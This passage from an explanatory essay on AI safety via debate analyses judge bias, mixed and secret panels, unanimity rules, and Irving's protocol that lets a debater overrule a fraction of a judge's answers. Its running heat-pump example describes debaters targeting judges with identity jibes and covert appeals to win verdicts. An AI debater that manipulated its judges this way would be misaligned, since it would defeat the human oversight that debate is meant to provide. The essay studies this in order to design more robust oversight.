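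In uniform panels of seven, discussion misled correct minority judges more often than it corrected mistaken ones. Minority judges with the correct general belief abandoned a right answer 17% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted the right answer 9% of the time. The reverse was true in diverse panels, where the figures were 11% and 28%.

The diverse panels differed in both their models and their personas, so the benefit may have come entirely from using different models rather than from mixing identities. Carro and colleagues also did not test diverse panels that voted without discussion, which would be the closest match to a secret vote by countrymen and newcomers.

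### How a mixed panel changes what debaters say

Jury theorems usually treat the judges' competence as fixed, but debaters choose their words to change how the judges vote. *When consensus acquits* similarly argues that the formal theory assumes independent, informative votes and so ignores the possibility that someone has captured the judges.

Human debaters already adapt to their judges. A contributor to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, who won a major international tournament, says competitors misuse buzzwords such as "structural reasons" and speak very quickly because judges reward these habits.

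Suppose the repair debater considers making its jibe about city folk in front of five judges. As in earlier examples, the evidence favours heat pumps by 1 on the log-odds scale and nobody has a prior lean. Without the jibe, repair wins a majority of the panel 12% of the time. The jibe moves each countryman 0.5 towards repair. It moves each newcomer towards heat pumps by either 0.5 or 1, depending on how offended the newcomers are.

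| Panel | Repair wins if newcomers move by 0.5 | Repair wins if newcomers move by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five countrymen | 28% | 28% |
| Three countrymen, two newcomers | 16% | 12% |
| Two countrymen, three newcomers | 11% | 6% |

Two newcomers on the panel remove most of the reward for the jibe. But the countrymen still hold the majority, so the jibe still helps the debater who makes it unless the newcomers take offence about twice as strongly as the countrymen are pleased. With three newcomers, the jibe hurts that debater, but the heat-pump debater now has a reason to mock farmers.

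Keeping the panel's membership secret would make it harder for debaters to target judges this way. If researchers drew each judge at random from a town split evenly between the groups, repair would have a 14% chance of winning after the jibe if newcomers were mildly offended, and a 10% chance if they were strongly offended. Over many debates, debaters might still learn the usual mix of judges from the verdicts.

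A debater could also look for an appeal that pleases one group without the other noticing. Saying that heat pumps look like something out of a glossy magazine might please countrymen and mean nothing to newcomers. Or the debater could appeal to an identity the whole panel shares, for example by saying, "This town doesn't take orders from the county." Both groups live in the town, so mixing them on a panel gives no protection against this appeal.

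Counting a verdict only when both groups agree is one way to weaken the majority's power. Suppose one countryman and one newcomer vote independently, with opposed leans of 0.7, so their log-odds of voting for heat pumps are 0.3 and 1.7. Among the verdicts where they agree, the odds for heat pumps are the product of the two judges' odds, so the log-odds add to 2 and the leans cancel. Heat pumps win 88% of these verdicts, the same share as with two neutral judges. A jibe that moved the two judges' log-odds equally in opposite directions would not change that share.

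The drawback is that the judges disagree in about 45% of debates, and researchers would have to discard those verdicts. A debater with the weaker case might then use identity appeals to divide the judges, because a discarded verdict is better for it than a loss.

Judges can also disagree without anyone having made an error. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Countrymen and newcomers may agree about how long the boiler will last and still disagree about whether lower bills now matter more than lower bills later. A vote can show which priority is more common on the panel, but Condorcet's theorem does not address which is right.

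### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Another approach is to design a debate that works even though the judge will make systematic errors. Geoffrey Irving, who was lead author on the original debate proposal, described such a protocol in a 2025 post for UK AISI.

In this version, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. The claim is broken into smaller questions, and a human judge answers some of them. Bob may choose a set of questions, covering at most a small fraction ε of them, on which he can replace the judge's answers with his own. If Alice and Bob can reason without limit, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite errors in any such set.

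Suppose Alice is arguing for repair and relies on the judge's belief that a boiler mended by a local man will last ten years. If loyalty has misled the judge, Bob can overrule that answer. He doesn't have to risk insulting the judge by trying to persuade him that he is biased.

Bob cannot write out every question he might want to overrule. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the claim comes up but before the debate begins. Whenever the debate needs an answer from the judge, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule it. Researchers reset Cliff each time and test him on a sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many.

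ε is hard to choose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that nobody can measure how often judges are wrong on questions without known answers. A reply to his comment offered two partial solutions. Researchers could pay larger, more expert teams to spend longer on some questions and compare their answers with the judge's. Or they could raise ε until debate stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest ε at which debate still makes useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

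The allowance also depends on which questions researchers count. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from the possibly very different ones that trained debaters put to the judge. A loyalty that affects a whole topic is a problem whichever set researchers count.

Suppose ε is 2%, and questions about heating country buildings make up 1% of the questions people normally face. Bob can then overrule the judge on the entire topic, including the answers the judge gets right. Alice could not establish any claim about the boiler that depended on the judge's judgement, even a true one. Wei Dai raised the same problem using the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Bob could overrule every answer relevant to one program while affecting only a tiny fraction of all programs.

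If researchers instead count the questions asked in the school debate, nearly all of them are about heating a country building. If loyalty makes the judge wrong on 40% of these, an allowance of 2% covers only a twentieth of his errors. Raising the allowance to 40% would let Bob overrule so many answers that Alice could probably never win.

A mixed panel could help researchers measure how often judges are wrong. When a countryman and a newcomer give different answers to a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of such questions, their error rates must average at least 15%. Researchers can calculate this minimum without knowing the correct answers. The true average could be much higher, because the two judges agree on any question they both get wrong.
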